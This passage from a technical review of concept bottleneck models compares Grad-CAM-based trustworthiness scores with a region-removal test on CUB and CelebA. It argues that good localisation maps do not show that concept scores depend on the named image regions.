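The trustworthiness score starts from a Grad-CAM map of the concept score. In EA-CBM, the concept score is an average over cells, so Grad-CAM gives exactly the positive part of ẽ. The grounding loss trains ẽ to be positive inside the region and negative outside. The trustworthiness score therefore measures whether that training carries over to new photographs. A high score is a real achievement, but it isn't independent evidence of what the model uses.

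The measure is also lenient. On CUB the 90-pixel window has to contain the keypoint, but in datasets with outlines it only has to touch the part. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would give lower scores. They also use whole photographs, whereas Huang and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird. An average bird would be about 126 pixels long if it were an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, so a window in the middle would cover most of it.

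A map that always peaked in the middle of the body could again score around 40 per cent, and the best existing model scores 56.2 per cent, not far above that. No fixed map could match EA-CBM's 98.4 per cent, so its maps must change with the concept.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, studied text classifiers whose training rewards attributions that match the words people consider relevant. Using attribution methods other than the one in training, they found that earlier work had overstated how much such training makes a classifier rely on those words. The image experiments in *Where Not to Learn* (2026) have two useful safeguards, since they use attribution methods that played no part in training and comparison models that receive the same masks. The paper still warns that agreement between maps and masks does not prove reliance.

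### Two very different scores for ProtoCBM

ProtoCBM scored only 27.6 per cent on CUB in Yan and colleagues' comparison. In its own paper, it scored 63 to 71 per cent on convolutional networks and 42 to 47 per cent on vision transformers. ProtoCBM was also far ahead of standard CBMs on transformers there, but in Yan and colleagues' comparison the sequential CBM scored 56.2 per cent, about twice as much as ProtoCBM.

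The network explains part of the difference. Yan and colleagues adapted ProtoCBM to CLIP's vision transformer, and with CLIP's convolutional network it scored 40.7 per cent. They also used instance-level labels, whereas Huang and colleagues used class-level ones. The change from cropped to whole photographs could raise or lower the score, since a smaller bird fits more easily into the window but leaves more background where a peak can fall.

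The choice of saliency map may matter just as much. Huang and colleagues scored ProtoCBM with its own prototype maps, while Yan and colleagues used Grad-CAM for every model. Each ProtoCBM prototype takes its value from the single best cell, so only that cell has a gradient. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all cells, so it can highlight cells that had no effect on the score, as it did in the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. In EA-CBM the gradient is the same in every cell, so averaging does not cause this problem. Using Grad-CAM for both models does not make the comparison fair, because it suits EA-CBM better than ProtoCBM.

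A similar problem affects SL-CBM, which also computes its own concept maps. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who developed it, evaluated it with those maps, while Yan and colleagues used Grad-CAM and found a trustworthiness score of 24.3 per cent.

### Removing the region

Yan and colleagues' removal test avoids these problems because it uses no map. They covered the named region in test photographs with the average colour of the rest of the picture and measured how much the concept score fell. For comparison, they also covered up to two control areas of about the same size elsewhere on the bird. If the named region were no more important than the controls, covering it would cause the larger fall about half the time. The last column below gives the extra fall from covering the named region, divided by the average size of the change from covering a control.

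| Model on CUB | Trustworthiness score (%) | Named region causes the larger fall (%) | Extra fall relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA-CBM without region losses | 17.8 | 66.3 | 1.43 |
| Matching and grounding only | 98.2 | 66.6 | 1.27 |
| Perturbation only | 23.5 | 95.2 | 4.65 |
| All three losses | 98.4 | 96.1 | 4.87 |
| CEM | 47.2 | 67.7 | 0.64 |
| ProtoCBM | 27.6 | 60.2 | 0.99 |
| PGCM | 51.7 | 83.7 | 4.76 |

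On CUB, matching and grounding made the maps almost perfect by the trustworthiness score, but the concept scores depended on the named region no more than before. The perturbation loss made the concept scores depend much more on the region, but most of the maps still peaked in the wrong place. On this dataset, then, the trustworthiness score was not a reliable sign of the dependence it is supposed to indicate. The separation between localisation and dependence was less sharp on CelebA, a collection of faces, where matching and grounding raised the middle figure from 76 to 91 per cent.

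Features that carry information from elsewhere in the picture could explain the good maps without the dependence. Another possible explanation is that Grad-CAM shows only positive evidence, while the concept score averages all of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the wing fills ten cells and that the map for "brown wing" has these values, ignoring the constant:

| Bird | Each of the 10 wing cells | Each of the 246 other cells | Concept score |
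|---|---|---|---|
| Brown head | +1 | −0.02 | +0.020 |
| Black head | +1 | −0.10 | −0.057 |

Grad-CAM would mark only the wing for both birds, and the grounding loss would be small for both, even though the whole difference between the two scores comes from cells outside the wing.

ProtoCBM, as Yan and colleagues adapted it, also did poorly on the removal test. Its figure of 60.2 per cent is the lowest in the table, so Grad-CAM can't be the only reason it does poorly. The PGCM did best among the existing models, but this version used the annotated regions to learn how to divide the photograph.

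For the full EA-CBM, the 96.1 per cent is better evidence than the trustworthiness score, but it isn't completely independent of training either, because the perturbation loss trains the model to pass almost the same test. The test photographs and the fill are new, but on CUB the squares have the same sizes and positions relative to the keypoints as in training.

A model could also pass the removal test without using the wing's colour. It could infer "brown wing" from the head and lower the score whenever the wing looks damaged. Covering the wing would then reduce the score, and covering a control would not. Instance-level labels discourage this strategy if enough training birds have wings and heads of different colours, but the test can't rule it out. A more direct test would use photographs in which the wing stays intact but changes colour, like the altered birds in SUB.
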